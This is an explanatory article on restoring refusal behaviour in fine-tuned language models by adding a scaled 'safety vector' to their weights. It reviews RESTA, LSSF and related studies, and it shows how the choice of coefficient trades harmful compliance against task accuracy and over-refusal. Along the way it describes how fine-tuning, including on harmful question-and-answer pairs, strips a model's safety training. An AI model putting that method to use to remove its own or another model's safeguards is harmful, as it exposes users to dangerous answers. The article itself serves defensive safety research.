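# Choosing the strength of a safety vector: harmful compliance, task accuracy and over-refusal in fine-tuned language models

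## What a safety vector is and what its coefficient does

A safety vector is a list of numbers, one for each weight of a language model. Engineers add it to the weights of a model that has become too willing to answer harmful requests after further training, which restores some of the model's refusals. They compute the vector by subtracting one model's weights from another's, and multiply it by a coefficient, γ, before adding it. A larger γ changes the model more, and a large γ can also affect its task accuracy and its willingness to answer harmless questions.

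Fine-tuning creates the need for such a repair. Developers train a chat model to refuse harmful requests, and other people then train it further on a smaller dataset for their own tasks. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that this further training can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless, though less than harmful data would. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, checked 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that got a compliant answer rose by at least 10 percentage points. One model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at first declined to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, its answer began with advice on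 researching the bank's security. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model still refused.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise the share of harmful answers from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%. They also found that a few safety examples restore refusals. Cao and colleagues found a likely reason. Before fine-tuning, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations and froze it. After fine-tuning, it could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138 models, which suggests that the models still represented the difference but no longer acted on it. This makes a repair that takes little compute plausible, though it doesn't show that adding a vector is the right one.

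### Task vectors

The best-known version of the repair is RESTA (REstoring Safety through Task Arithmetic), from Bhardwaj, Do and Poria's *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024). It builds on task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. Task arithmetic uses task vectors, and a task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the task vector's entry for that weight is 0.03. Adding the vector to a related model tends to make it better at the task, and subtracting the vector tends to make it worse at the task. Adding several vectors can improve a model at several tasks at once.

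It is not obvious why adding a safety vector to a model's weights should work, since a network's output is far from a simple sum of its weights. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, a study of models that handle images and text, attributes the success of this kind of arithmetic to weight disentanglement, which means that different directions in the space of weights control the model's behaviour on separate sets of inputs. A perfectly disentangled safety vector would change only the answers to harmful requests, so there would be no need to worry about making γ too large. In practice the separation is imperfect, which is why choosing γ involves trade-offs.

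### Building the safety vector

Bhardwaj and colleagues define the ideal safety vector as the weights of the safety-trained model minus its weights before safety training. They don't use this vector because the usual training methods reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference contains both. Adding it to a fine-tuned model would affect the model's general manner of answering as well as its refusals.

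They build a substitute by going the other way, from safe to unsafe:

1. Start from the safety-trained model, in their case Llama-2-7B-Chat.
2. Fine-tune a copy on the English Alpaca data, put the 550 harmful questions of their CatQA benchmark to it, and keep 100 questions that it answered harmfully, together with the answers.
3. Train a fresh copy of the safety-trained model on those 100 pairs. This is the unaligned model. It now answers harmful questions, and Bhardwaj and colleagues rely on earlier work of their own for the claim that it stays otherwise useful.
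4. Subtract the unaligned model's weights from the safety-trained model's weights. The result is the safety vector.

They computed one vector for full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and another for low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the weights. They used each vector for all five of their fine-tuning datasets.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that the plain difference is a poor candidate. The researchers took fine-tuning updates from maths data and from harmful data, and kept only the part of each update that lay along the main directions of that difference. Maths accuracy and harmfulness both rose more than they did along random directions, so the main directions strongly affect behaviour of any sort. The finding also held when they trained the base model on safety data alone, which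 is a problem for the substitute too, because it shows that a narrow training set doesn't guarantee a vector that captures only safety.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call the unaligned model "an estimate of" the model before safety training. This is a fair description of the unaligned model's behavior but probably wrong about its weights. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples and compared the resulting weight change with the difference between the aligned and unaligned versions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity averaged 0.0006, whereas it would have been close to −1 if harmful training had simply undone safety training. So a safety vector is better understood as the reverse of one harmful training run than as a record of what safety training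 added.

### The repair formula and RESTA's algebra

Write S for the weights of the safety-trained model, U for those of the unaligned model and F for those of the fine-tuned model that needs repair. The safety vector is v = S − U, and the repair is

repaired weights = F + γv.

Setting γ to 0 leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged, and setting it to 1 adds the full difference between the safe and unaligned copies. The formula also allows values above 1.

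Some papers instead use a harm vector, h = U − S, which is the safety vector with its sign reversed (h = −v). Subtracting γh from the fine-tuned weights therefore gives F + γv. The formula can also be written as a weighted sum of models. *LSSF* (2026), which runs RESTA for comparison, gives weights of 1, 1 and −1 to the compromised, base and unaligned models. If "base" means the safety-trained model, as it does in RESTA, this sum is F + S − U, which is the repair with γ = 1.

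Bhardwaj and colleagues justify the formula with a short piece of algebra. Suppose an ideal fine-tuning run would have moved the safety-trained weights by some amount t, which teaches the task and does no harm. The real run, they assume, did that and also removed λ units of the safety vector:

F = S + t − λv.

Adding γ units back gives

F + γv = S + t − (λ − γ)v.

When γ equals λ, the last term is zero, leaving S + t, a model with the new skill and all of its old safety. When γ is smaller than λ, some of the damage remains. When γ is larger, the repair moves the model past the safety-trained model, in the direction away from the unaligned copy.

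Nobody observes λ, so this can't be used directly to set γ. Take a single weight that is 0.50 in the safety-trained model and 0.30 in the unaligned one, so that v is 0.20, and suppose fine-tuning moves it to 0.52. The task may have needed a shift of 0.02 while safety lost nothing (λ = 0), but the weight would also end at 0.52 if the task needed 0.10 and λ was 0.4, or if the task needed 0.22 and λ was 1. Using more weights doesn't help, because each one adds an unknown task shift along with its equation, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations.

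One could get around this by assuming that the ideal task shift has no component along v, and then calculating λ from how far fine-tuning moved the weights against v. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) reports that, during fine-tuning on useful data, the direction that improves the task and the direction that makes the model more harmful had a cosine similarity above 0.3 across many layers. This supports RESTA's account of how harmless training can make a model more harmful. But it also makes the assumption risky, since the task may need some of the shared movement.

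### How far to trust the assumption

The algebra treats lost safety as a multiple of one fixed vector, the same for every task. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *You Snooze, You Lose*. For each of eight professional fields, they trained one LoRA add-on on the field's data alone and another on the same data mixed with safety examples. The difference between the two is the correction that would make the unsafe one safe. These corrections pointed in almost unrelated directions across fields, so a medical add-on needed a different correction from a legal one. Their starting models had never had safety training, which weakens the comparison, because RESTA restores refusals that a model once had. Still, the result is evidence against a single vector matching the lost safety in every task.

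*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models safety as depending on a small group of sensitive directions. Fine-tuning may start out avoiding them all, but the curvature of the training objective then bends its path towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss of alignment early in training grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by sixteen. A single safety vector can cancel only the movement that lies along it, and if the theory is right, the size of that movement depends on how long the fine-tuning ran.

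A model's behaviour can also change back without its weights doing so. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to suppress refusal, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning, on data with roughly one refusal in a thousand examples, then raised it to 61%. Yet across all their experiments, fine-tuning restored on average only 0.4% of what the edits had removed from the weights, so refusal mostly returned through other weight changes. Fine-tuning that weakens refusal might also work through other weight changes, in which case λ could be close to zero in a model that has lost most of its safety.

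Adding a safety vector can still work, because a push towards refusal can offset a loss of safety that came about in some other way. But γ can no longer be read as an estimate of λ, only as a setting whose effects someone has to measure. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat it that way in practice. They never estimate λ, and they use γ = 0.5 throughout their main experiments.

### What to measure

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Papers also call it the attack success rate, the unsafety score or the unsafe rate. Someone has to decide which answers count as harmful, and that decider is the judge: a person, a trained classifier or, most often now, another language model with written instructions. For a set of N harmful prompts,

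harmful compliance rate = (number of answers the judge labels harmful) ÷ N.

Studies differ in how they score answers. Bhardwaj and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and divided by only the number of answers it labelled, because its content filter kept it from labelling some. By that measure, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 2.18% on CatQA before fine-tuning and 33.57% after low-rank fine-tuning, averaged over the five datasets. Cao and colleagues had their judges classify each answer as refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherent text, and counted only compliance. Under this scheme, a model gets an excellent safety score even if γ is so large that the model produces only incoherent text.

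Task accuracy is the model's score on the task it was fine-tuned for, and the repair should keep the gain from fine-tuning. In RESTA's maths experiment with low-rank fine-tuning, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 22.74% to 26.38%. A repair that brought it back to 22.74% would have erased that gain, however safe the model became.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, especially ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Harmful compliance and task accuracy don't detect it, because a model that refuses everything outside its task has a harmful compliance rate of zero and may still do its maths well. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, score over-refusal separately, by majority vote of three judges. In their results, eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points worse than it on safety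 but 2.6 points better on over-refusal. Part of the apparent damage from fine-tuning may be a general drop in refusals, and a repair that reverses the drop can bring back refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

Measuring a repaired model at several values of γ is called a sweep, and each value gives one point on the three measures. These numbers are invented:

| γ | Harmful compliance | Task accuracy | Over-refusal |
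|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 70% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 69% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 8% | 64% | 21% |

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The setting γ = 0.6 dominates γ = 1.0 because it has the same harmful compliance and does better on task accuracy and over-refusal. Neither 0.3 nor 0.6 dominates the other, since 0.3 is better on task accuracy and over-refusal and 0.6 is better on harmful compliance. These two form the frontier, or Pareto curve, which is the set of tested settings that no other tested setting dominates. A sweep can rule out γ = 1.0, but choosing between 0.3 and 0.6 requires judging whether 12 points less harmful compliance justifies losing one point of accuracy and adding four points of over-refusal, which depends on who will use the model and for what.

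## Why the same coefficient means different things in different papers

The repair adds the product γv to the fine-tuned weights, so γ has no meaning apart from the size of v. If someone doubles every entry of the safety vector and halves γ, the repaired model is the same:

F + γv = F + (γ/2)(2v).

The usual measure of a vector's size is its norm, ‖v‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A coefficient multiplies the vector used in that paper, and two papers' vectors can have very different norms, so the same coefficient can produce changes of different sizes.

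### What sets the size of the vector

The norm depends on how the unaligned model was trained. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image tasks at two learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Raising it tenfold, with the same number of steps, made the task vectors five to seven times larger. The number of steps, the optimizer and the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, also affect the norm. These were image models, but safety vectors also come from gradient training, so the same settings should affect their norms.

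The amount of harmful data matters partly because more data usually means more steps. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their unaligned model on 100 harmful pairs, while *LSSF* used 500 pairs and went through them three times. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, used a whole dataset of about 388 harmful questions. The length of training can also change what the vector does in ways that a different γ can't fix. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, found that too few steps gave a vector that barely improved safety and still hurt coding ability. Too many steps gave a vector that again did little for safety, probably because the unaligned model had overfitted to its harmful examples.

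Full and low-rank fine-tuning produce different vectors, yet Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for both. On CatQA, the plain repair cut average harmful compliance by 61% after low-rank fine-tuning (from 33.57% to 13.22%) and by 79% after full fine-tuning (from 22.16% to 4.68%). The same coefficient clearly had different effects, though vector size may not be the reason, because the fine-tuned models differed too. Low-rank files also make it easy to apply the wrong coefficient by mistake, because they store a weight change as two small matrices to be multiplied together, and scaling both by γ scales the change by γ².

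Some methods remove entries from the vector before adding it. Hazra and colleagues leave the 10% of entries with the largest absolute values unchanged and set the rest to zero. The resulting norm is between 32% and 100% of the original, and about 66% if the entries follow a bell curve. DARE (Drop And REscale) deletes entries at random with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, which increases the norm by a factor of about 1/√(1 − p). One version of RESTA uses DARE with p = 0.3 but applies it to the fine-tuning change, so the safety vector keeps its size while the change it is meant to correct grows by about 20%.

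### Three published coefficients

| Work | Coefficient | What it multiplies | Harmful training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 0.5 | The whole safety vector | 100 pairs |
| Hazra and colleagues | 2 to 3 | The largest 10% of entries | About 388 questions |
| *LSSF* | 1.5 | The leading direction of a low-rank projection, before squaring | 500 pairs |

Hazra and colleagues use coefficients of 2 to 3, four to six times as large as Bhardwaj and colleagues', but they apply them to a trimmed vector. Under the bell-curve assumption, 2 to 3 copies of that vector are only as long as 1.3 to 2 copies of the untrimmed one. The two papers also use different vectors, so we can't tell which edit was larger without the vectors' norms.

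The mismatch also affects comparisons between methods. *LSSF* runs RESTA as a baseline with weights equivalent to γ = 1, twice the value Bhardwaj and colleagues used. It also trains the vector on five times as many harmful pairs. This version of RESTA lowered the accuracy of a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, fine-tuned to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic, from 63% to 25%. Bhardwaj and colleagues reported an average loss of about 2.4% in their low-rank experiments. The models and tasks differ, but some of the accuracy loss in *LSSF* may come from the larger edit rather than a weakness in RESTA itself.

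### The squared weight in LSSF

*LSSF* adds only the part of the safety vector that lies along certain directions. To find them, it runs 128 harmful questions with safe refusals through the safety-trained model and records the outputs of each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition then splits these outputs into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σ that measures its strength. The method keeps the strongest r directions, u₁ to uᵣ, and gives direction i the weight

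αᵢ = 1 + (α₁ − 1)(σᵢ − σᵣ)/(σ₁ − σᵣ).

With α₁ = 1.5, the weights run from 1.5 on the leading direction down to 1 on the last. *LSSF* multiplies each direction by its weight, collects the results as the columns of a matrix U′, and forms the projection P′ = U′U′ᵀ. Each weighted direction enters that product twice, so the weight enters squared:

P′v = α₁²u₁(u₁ᵀv) + … + αᵣ²uᵣ(uᵣᵀv).

The part of the safety vector along the leading direction is therefore multiplied by 1.5² = 2.25, and the part along the last direction by 1. For a direction whose singular value is halfway between those of the leading and last directions, the factor is 1.25², or about 1.56. Any part of the vector outside the r directions is removed.

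The final repair formula, F + αP′v, may add a further factor. Its α has no subscript and no separate definition. The multipliers stay at 2.25 and 1 if this α is 1, but become 3.375 and 1.5 if it is also 1.5. The paper doesn't specify which value applies and links to no code. The value 1.5 appears only in a caption, above results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, also without a subscript. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper could apply an edit 50% too large or a third too small.

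The right weight also depends on how much the projection discards. The 1.5 came from a setting with a retention threshold of 0.9 (a higher threshold keeps more directions). In a separate experiment with a threshold of 0.5, the repaired model came close to the safety-trained model's refusal rate only when the weight exceeded 2.5, or 6.25 after squaring.

Like *LSSF*, *Safety at One Shot* (2026) has a hidden multiplier. It multiplies its coefficient by the learning rate and applies the product to a low-rank correction, so only that product can be compared with γ.

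### When one vector is much larger than another

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of a difference in size between two task vectors. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google, to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm, and another to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so their directions barely conflicted. But the refusal vector was four to five times larger in every layer, with norms of 0.84 to 1.41 against 0.20 to 0.35.

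The researchers then merged the two models with equal weights, using four standard methods. The merged models refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, close to the refusal model's 88%. Accuracy at classifying harm fell from 77% to at most 12.9%, worse than guessing among four levels. The merged models also answered only 73% to 81% of harmless prompts, compared with 93% for the original Gemma model.

Yoshida and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect the larger of two vectors to dominate their sum. If the vectors are perpendicular and the smaller is δ times the size of the larger, the sum has a cosine similarity of 1/√(1 + δ²) with the larger and δ/√(1 + δ²) with the smaller. For a refusal vector four to five times as large as the classification vector, the similarity is about 0.97 to 0.98 with the refusal vector and 0.20 to 0.24 with the classification vector. *Task Alignment* (2026) reports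 the same bias towards larger vectors in vision models and tests the simple remedy of shrinking every vector to the smallest norm before averaging.

This geometry doesn't fully explain the collapse, since the sum still contains all of the smaller vector. The classification skill disappears only if the larger change interferes with it or the merging weakens it directly. Plain averaging, for example, halves both vectors, and half of the classification vector might be too little to produce the skill even without the larger vector.

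Choudhary and colleagues tested the size explanation by retraining the refusal model on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, to match the classification data. This cut the number of large weight changes about fortyfold. Models merged with three of the four methods still scored no more than 10.5% on classification. The fourth method, which drops entries at random, produced a model that reached 20%, but its refusal rate fell to 29%. Size therefore seems to matter but is probably not the only cause. The smaller refusal vector also came from a model that refused less to begin with (77%), so the effects of size and weaker refusal are hard to separate. A cleaner test would be to merge the original models after matching their norms, which the researchers leave to future work.

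### A unit for comparing papers

A better number to report than γ alone is the size of the edit relative to the size of the fine-tuning change:

relative size = γ‖v‖ ÷ ‖F − S‖.

Doubling v and halving γ leaves this ratio unchanged. v should be the vector actually added, after any trimming, projection or hidden multiplier.

Wu and colleagues set the coefficient to β times the norm of the fine-tuning change divided by the norm of the safety vector, with β = 0.1 by default. Their β is nearly the ratio above, except that they measure the fine-tuning change from the pretrained model, before any safety training. They also shrink the vector further in layers where it overlaps with the task.

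In their results, adding the safety vector to a coding model at γ = 1, without any scaling, had almost no effect. The unsafe rate was 80.6%, against 80.2% before, and the coding score didn't change. With scaling, the unsafe rate fell to 2.9%. The unscaled vector was probably too small, in which case scaling helped by making it larger. The paper instead presents scaling as a way to stop a large safety vector from interfering with the task.

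The size of the vector may also explain why RESTA worked so unevenly in the same paper. It cut the unsafe rate of a Llama-3 coding model from 80.2% to 2.0%, but that of a Mistral model only from 64.8% to 64.5%, and the Mistral model's coding scores were identical to three decimal places. Unless the vector was very small, it would probably have changed the unsafe rate or the coding scores more than this, even if it pointed in the wrong direction.

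The ratio is worth computing for each layer as well as for the whole model. *MAGIC* (2025) argues that, if a network responds roughly linearly to small weight changes, a vector's effect on a layer's output is proportional to its norm in that layer. An overall figure can hide large differences, as in this example with invented norms and γ = 0.5:

| Part of the model | ‖v‖ | ‖F − S‖ | Relative size |
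|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| Layers 1–16 | 0.56 | 3.84 | 0.07 |
| Layers 17–32 | 1.92 | 1.12 | 0.86 |

The squared norms of the two halves add up to the squared overall norm (0.56² + 1.92² = 2.00²). Overall, the edit is a quarter as large as the fine-tuning change, but it is almost as large as that change in the second half of the model and very small relative to it in the first half. A second team whose vector has a norm of 0.50 would need γ = 2 to reach the same overall ratio on this model. If it copied γ = 0.5, its ratio would be 0.06.

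The ratio can be misleading when fine-tuning is very light, because its denominator, ‖F − S‖, is then small and even a modest edit gives a high ratio. It's therefore best to report the two norms as well.

An edit's effect also depends on its direction. If an edit has length 1 and the fine-tuning change has length 4, an edit pointing exactly against the change undoes a quarter of what the model learned, including the task. An edit perpendicular to the change undoes none of it. Cosine similarity distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't show whether the edit restores refusals. A random vector would also be nearly perpendicular to the fine-tuning change and would probably restore none.

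Hazra and colleagues' results suggest that direction matters in practice. They compared their trimmed vector with the full one on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions. For one maths model, harmful compliance fell from 56.7% to 20.0% with the trimmed vector but only to 36.0% with the full one. For another, the results were similar, at 51.4% with the trimmed vector and 50.8% with the full one. They report coefficients of 2 to 3 for all their experiments, so the full vector probably made the larger edit in both models, but it had no clear advantage in either.

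## How safety and task accuracy change as the coefficient grows

Fine-tuning brings the task loss, the measure of error that training minimises, close to a minimum. Near that minimum, a small change to the model's weights in any direction barely raises the loss, but larger changes raise it increasingly fast. Small coefficients should therefore barely affect the task, while larger ones should harm performance at an increasing rate. Published results partly support this prediction, but the coefficient at which performance starts to drop noticeably varies widely between models, and one attempt to restore safety made a model less safe.

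### The expansion of the task loss

Write L for the task loss. When γ is small,

L(F + γv) ≈ L(F) + γ(g·v) + ½γ²(vᵀHv).

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how those slopes change as the weights change. The product g·v is the slope of the loss in the direction of the safety vector v, and vᵀHv is the loss's curvature in that direction.

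The linear term is zero if fine-tuning ended exactly at a minimum, where g is zero, or if v is perpendicular to g. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026), which calculates how much merging can hurt each task, assumes the term is zero. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) allows for a nonzero term because fine-tuned models are not exactly at a minimum. This is more realistic, since people usually stop fine-tuning after a fixed number of passes through the data.

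The leftover slope probably works against the repair. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* found that the direction that improves the task overlaps with the direction that makes the model more harmful, and a safety vector is meant to point away from harm. If fine-tuning stopped early, adding the vector would then undo some task learning from the start. The invented numbers below compare the two cases, with a curvature of 0.08:

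| γ | Added loss with no slope | Added loss with a slope of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

If there is no slope, doubling γ always quadruples the drop in task performance. Adding a slope triples the drop at γ = 0.25 but hardly changes it at γ = 2.

Safety should at first improve roughly in proportion to γ, while the loss in task accuracy is closer to proportional to γ². Fine-tuning didn't aim to reduce harmful answers, so the fine-tuned model is not at a minimum for them, and moving along the safety vector should reduce them. Halving a small γ halves the safety gain but cuts the accuracy loss to about a quarter, which is why small coefficients can seem to have almost no effect on accuracy. The safety gains must eventually shrink because harmful compliance can't fall below zero.

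Accuracy doesn't track loss exactly. It changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so it can stay level while the loss rises and then drop suddenly. *MAP* (2024), a method for choosing coefficients when merging models, avoids the problem by fitting a quadratic to the measured scores themselves. It doesn't compute g or H. With two task vectors, it can fit the curve to the scores of 20 merged models. A single safety vector needs only

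score ≈ e + bγ + aγ²,

which has three unknowns, so three tested values of γ determine the curve and a fourth can check it.

### Where the approximation fails

The expansion leaves out a remainder that grows with the cube of the edit's length. Doubling γ multiplies that remainder by about eight but the quadratic term by only four, so the approximation gets worse as γ grows.

Task accuracy may also drop abruptly as γ grows. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) measured safety along straight lines in weight space, either in a random direction from a model or between two models. A sweep over γ does the same along the safety vector. The paper introduced the "safety basin", a region around a model's weights outside which the model stops being safe, and *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on this idea. If task accuracy has a similar basin, it will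 stay nearly flat during a sweep until γ reaches the edge, and a quadratic fitted to the flat part will not predict the drop.

The width of a basin depends on the direction. A safety vector probably reaches the edge sooner than a random vector of the same length, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that weight changes along the main directions of safety training affect behaviour more than changes along random ones. A large enough γ could also push the model out of the region where it refuses reliably. RESTA's algebra doesn't account for this, because it treats any increase in γ as movement further from the unaligned model.

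### RESTA's own results

Bhardwaj and colleagues published one sweep of the coefficient γ, using a Llama-2-7B-Chat model they had fine-tuned on the Chinese version of Alpaca. They added increasing amounts of the safety vector and measured safety on CatQA. Up to γ = 1, task performance stayed close to that of the fine-tuned model, while safety rose to the level of the original Llama-2.

This is the expected shape, but a flat accuracy line is weak evidence that the model kept what it learned if fine-tuning barely raised the score. The researchers test Chinese with XCOPA, which asks a model to pick the more plausible of two causes or effects, so guessing scores 50%. Llama-2 scored 61.4% before fine-tuning and 65.0% after low-rank fine-tuning. A repaired model could therefore lose the whole benefit of fine-tuning and drop only 3.6 points.

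Their main experiments cover five datasets at γ = 0.5. The cuts in harmful compliance there, 61% after low-rank fine-tuning and 79% after full fine-tuning, came at an average task cost of 2.41% and 0.47%. These are the low-rank results:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful compliance, before → after repair | Task score of Llama-2 | Task score, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 36.03% → 14.98% | 61.40% | 65.00% → 64.20% |
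| Hindi | 21.16% → 6.20% | 35.62% | 41.49% → 40.64% |
| English | 33.21% → 13.54% | 87.00% | 90.00% → 89.00% |
| Code | 46.39% → 20.93% | 11.59% | 15.85% → 14.63% |
| Maths | 31.07% → 10.46% | 22.74% | 26.38% → 26.38% |

The 2.41% is an average of relative declines. In percentage points, the average loss is about 0.8. Almost two thirds of the 2.41% comes from the coding model, whose score fell by the equivalent of two of HumanEval's 164 coding problems.

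Yet fine-tuning had improved these scores by only three to six points, so the repair removed about a fifth of the improvement on average, and a third of it for English. After full fine-tuning, it removed only about 1%. Someone who fine-tuned a model to gain four points will care more about how much of that gain is lost than about the 2.41%.

After the repair, harmful compliance in the low-rank models still averaged 13.22%, about six times Llama-2's 2.18%. The sweep of γ on the Chinese model suggests that a larger γ would have removed much of that difference with little loss of task accuracy, at least for that model.

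### The same repair at γ = 1 on newer models

The RESTA baseline in *LSSF* shows that γ = 1 can give very poor results in other settings. The table gives results before and after the repair for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The task score is accuracy for the two topic-classification tasks, AG's News and Yahoo Answers, and BLEU for medical answers. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer.

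| Model and task | Task score | Refusal on AdvBench | Refusal on HarmfulQA | Refusal on CatQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.19 → 0.92 |
| Qwen, Yahoo | 0.68 → 0.63 | 0.20 → 0.94 | 0.52 → 0.92 | 0.12 → 0.81 |
| Qwen, medical | 0.44 → 0.34 | 0.21 → 0.99 | 0.54 → 0.91 | 0.15 → 0.95 |
| Llama, news | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.04 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.91 | 0.12 → 0.72 |
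| Llama, Yahoo | 0.63 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.33 | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.12 → 0.62 |
| Llama, medical | 0.44 → 0.18 | 0.11 → 0.91 | 0.49 → 0.99 | 0.12 → 0.97 |

The repaired Qwen news model kept all of its accuracy and refused almost everything it should have, which agrees with Bhardwaj and colleagues' sweep. Llama lost 17 points on the same task. Its vector may have been longer, or its task loss may have curved more steeply in that direction, but the paper doesn't report the vector norms that would help tell which. Either way, γ = 1 is not a reliably safe limit across models. The loss also depends on the task, and for Qwen it ranged from nothing on news to almost a quarter of its BLEU score on medical answers.

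A sweep in *TRACE* (2026) also found a large loss of task accuracy. The setting is a company that fine-tunes models for many customers and applies the same repair strength to all of them. As the strength of RESTA increased, the safety rate of a malicious customer's model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, while the task accuracy of a benign customer's model fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. These results show why using one γ for every customer is a bad idea. A strength that still left about a quarter of the malicious customer's answers unsafe removed most of the benign model's accuracy, even though the benign model presumably needed much less repair. Because the figures come from two different models, they don't show that any single model has to lose 44 points of accuracy to become that much safer.

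Some searches stop at coefficients too small to show where accuracy starts to collapse. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which rebuilt RESTA with different harmful data, tried only coefficients from 0.1 to 0.5, which is enough to test whether a mild repair works.

### Whether a damaged model explains the odd results

After the repair, the Llama model trained on Yahoo Answers refused 86% of HarmfulQA prompts but only 33% of AdvBench prompts. The edit had clearly damaged the model, as its accuracy had fallen to 25% on a task with ten categories, where guessing would get about 10%. The damage could also have affected its refusals, because the model has to recognise a harmful request and write a suitable reply.

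Part of the gap between HarmfulQA and AdvBench existed before the repair, when the model refused 49% of HarmfulQA prompts and 4% of AdvBench prompts. Different starting points don't explain all of it, because the repair eliminated 73% of the unsafe answers on HarmfulQA and only 30% on AdvBench. Damage alone doesn't explain the low AdvBench score either, because the Llama medical model lost more than half of its BLEU score and still refused 91% of AdvBench prompts.

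Refusal rates may not show whether a damaged model is refusing. *LSSF* uses Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels each answer safe or unsafe, and apparently counts every safe answer as a refusal, so meaningless text might count as one. On AdvBench, the classifier labelled two thirds of the Yahoo model's answers unsafe, which suggests that many had harmful content. If the answers had been mostly nonsense that the classifier labelled safe, the refusal rate should have been high.

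Other judges may score incoherent answers differently. Wu and colleagues applied three repair and merging methods to a Qwen2.5 coding model. The resulting models scored zero on coding and often produced repeated symbols or invalid characters. MD-Judge, the judge they used, labelled 55% to 76% of these models' answers unsafe, compared with 32% before the repair. A broken model can therefore look very safe or very dangerous depending on the judge. Reading a sample of answers, or counting incoherent ones separately as Cao and colleagues did, would distinguish broken models from safe or dangerous ones.

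### A repair that increased harmful answers

Wu and colleagues also ran RESTA on three models based on Llama-3-8B, without reporting the coefficient:

| Fine-tuned model | Unsafe rate, before → after | Task score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% → 2.0% | 67.4% → 61.6% |
| Maths | 47.1% → 4.2% | 59.7% → 44.3% |
| Medical | 8.3% → 23.3% | 73.7% → 61.7% |

The medical model became almost three times as likely to give an unsafe answer. Its rate of unsafe answers rose most on CatQA, from 11.8% to 42.5%, and on DangerousQA, a set of 200 toxic questions, from 2.5% to 29.0%. It rose less on HarmfulQA, from 6.9% to 11.6%.

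On the fourth set, SaladBench, the unsafe rate reportedly fell from 22.3% to 10.8%, but the first figure may be wrong. The four rates before the repair average 10.9%, while the published average is 8.3%. The published average would be right if the SaladBench rate before the repair was 12.0%, but then the repair hardly changed that rate. With either figure, the overall unsafe rate at least doubled.

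Overshooting explains the medical model's result better than incoherent output or a loss of task skill. The model began close to the 3.0% unsafe rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the safety-trained model that Wu and colleagues use as their benchmark, so it had little safety to recover. An edit that suits a badly compromised model could have pushed this one out of its safety basin. The medical model was probably still coherent, since it answered 61.7% of medical exam questions correctly. The maths model lost more points of task accuracy and became much safer, so losing task skill does not necessarily make a model unsafe.

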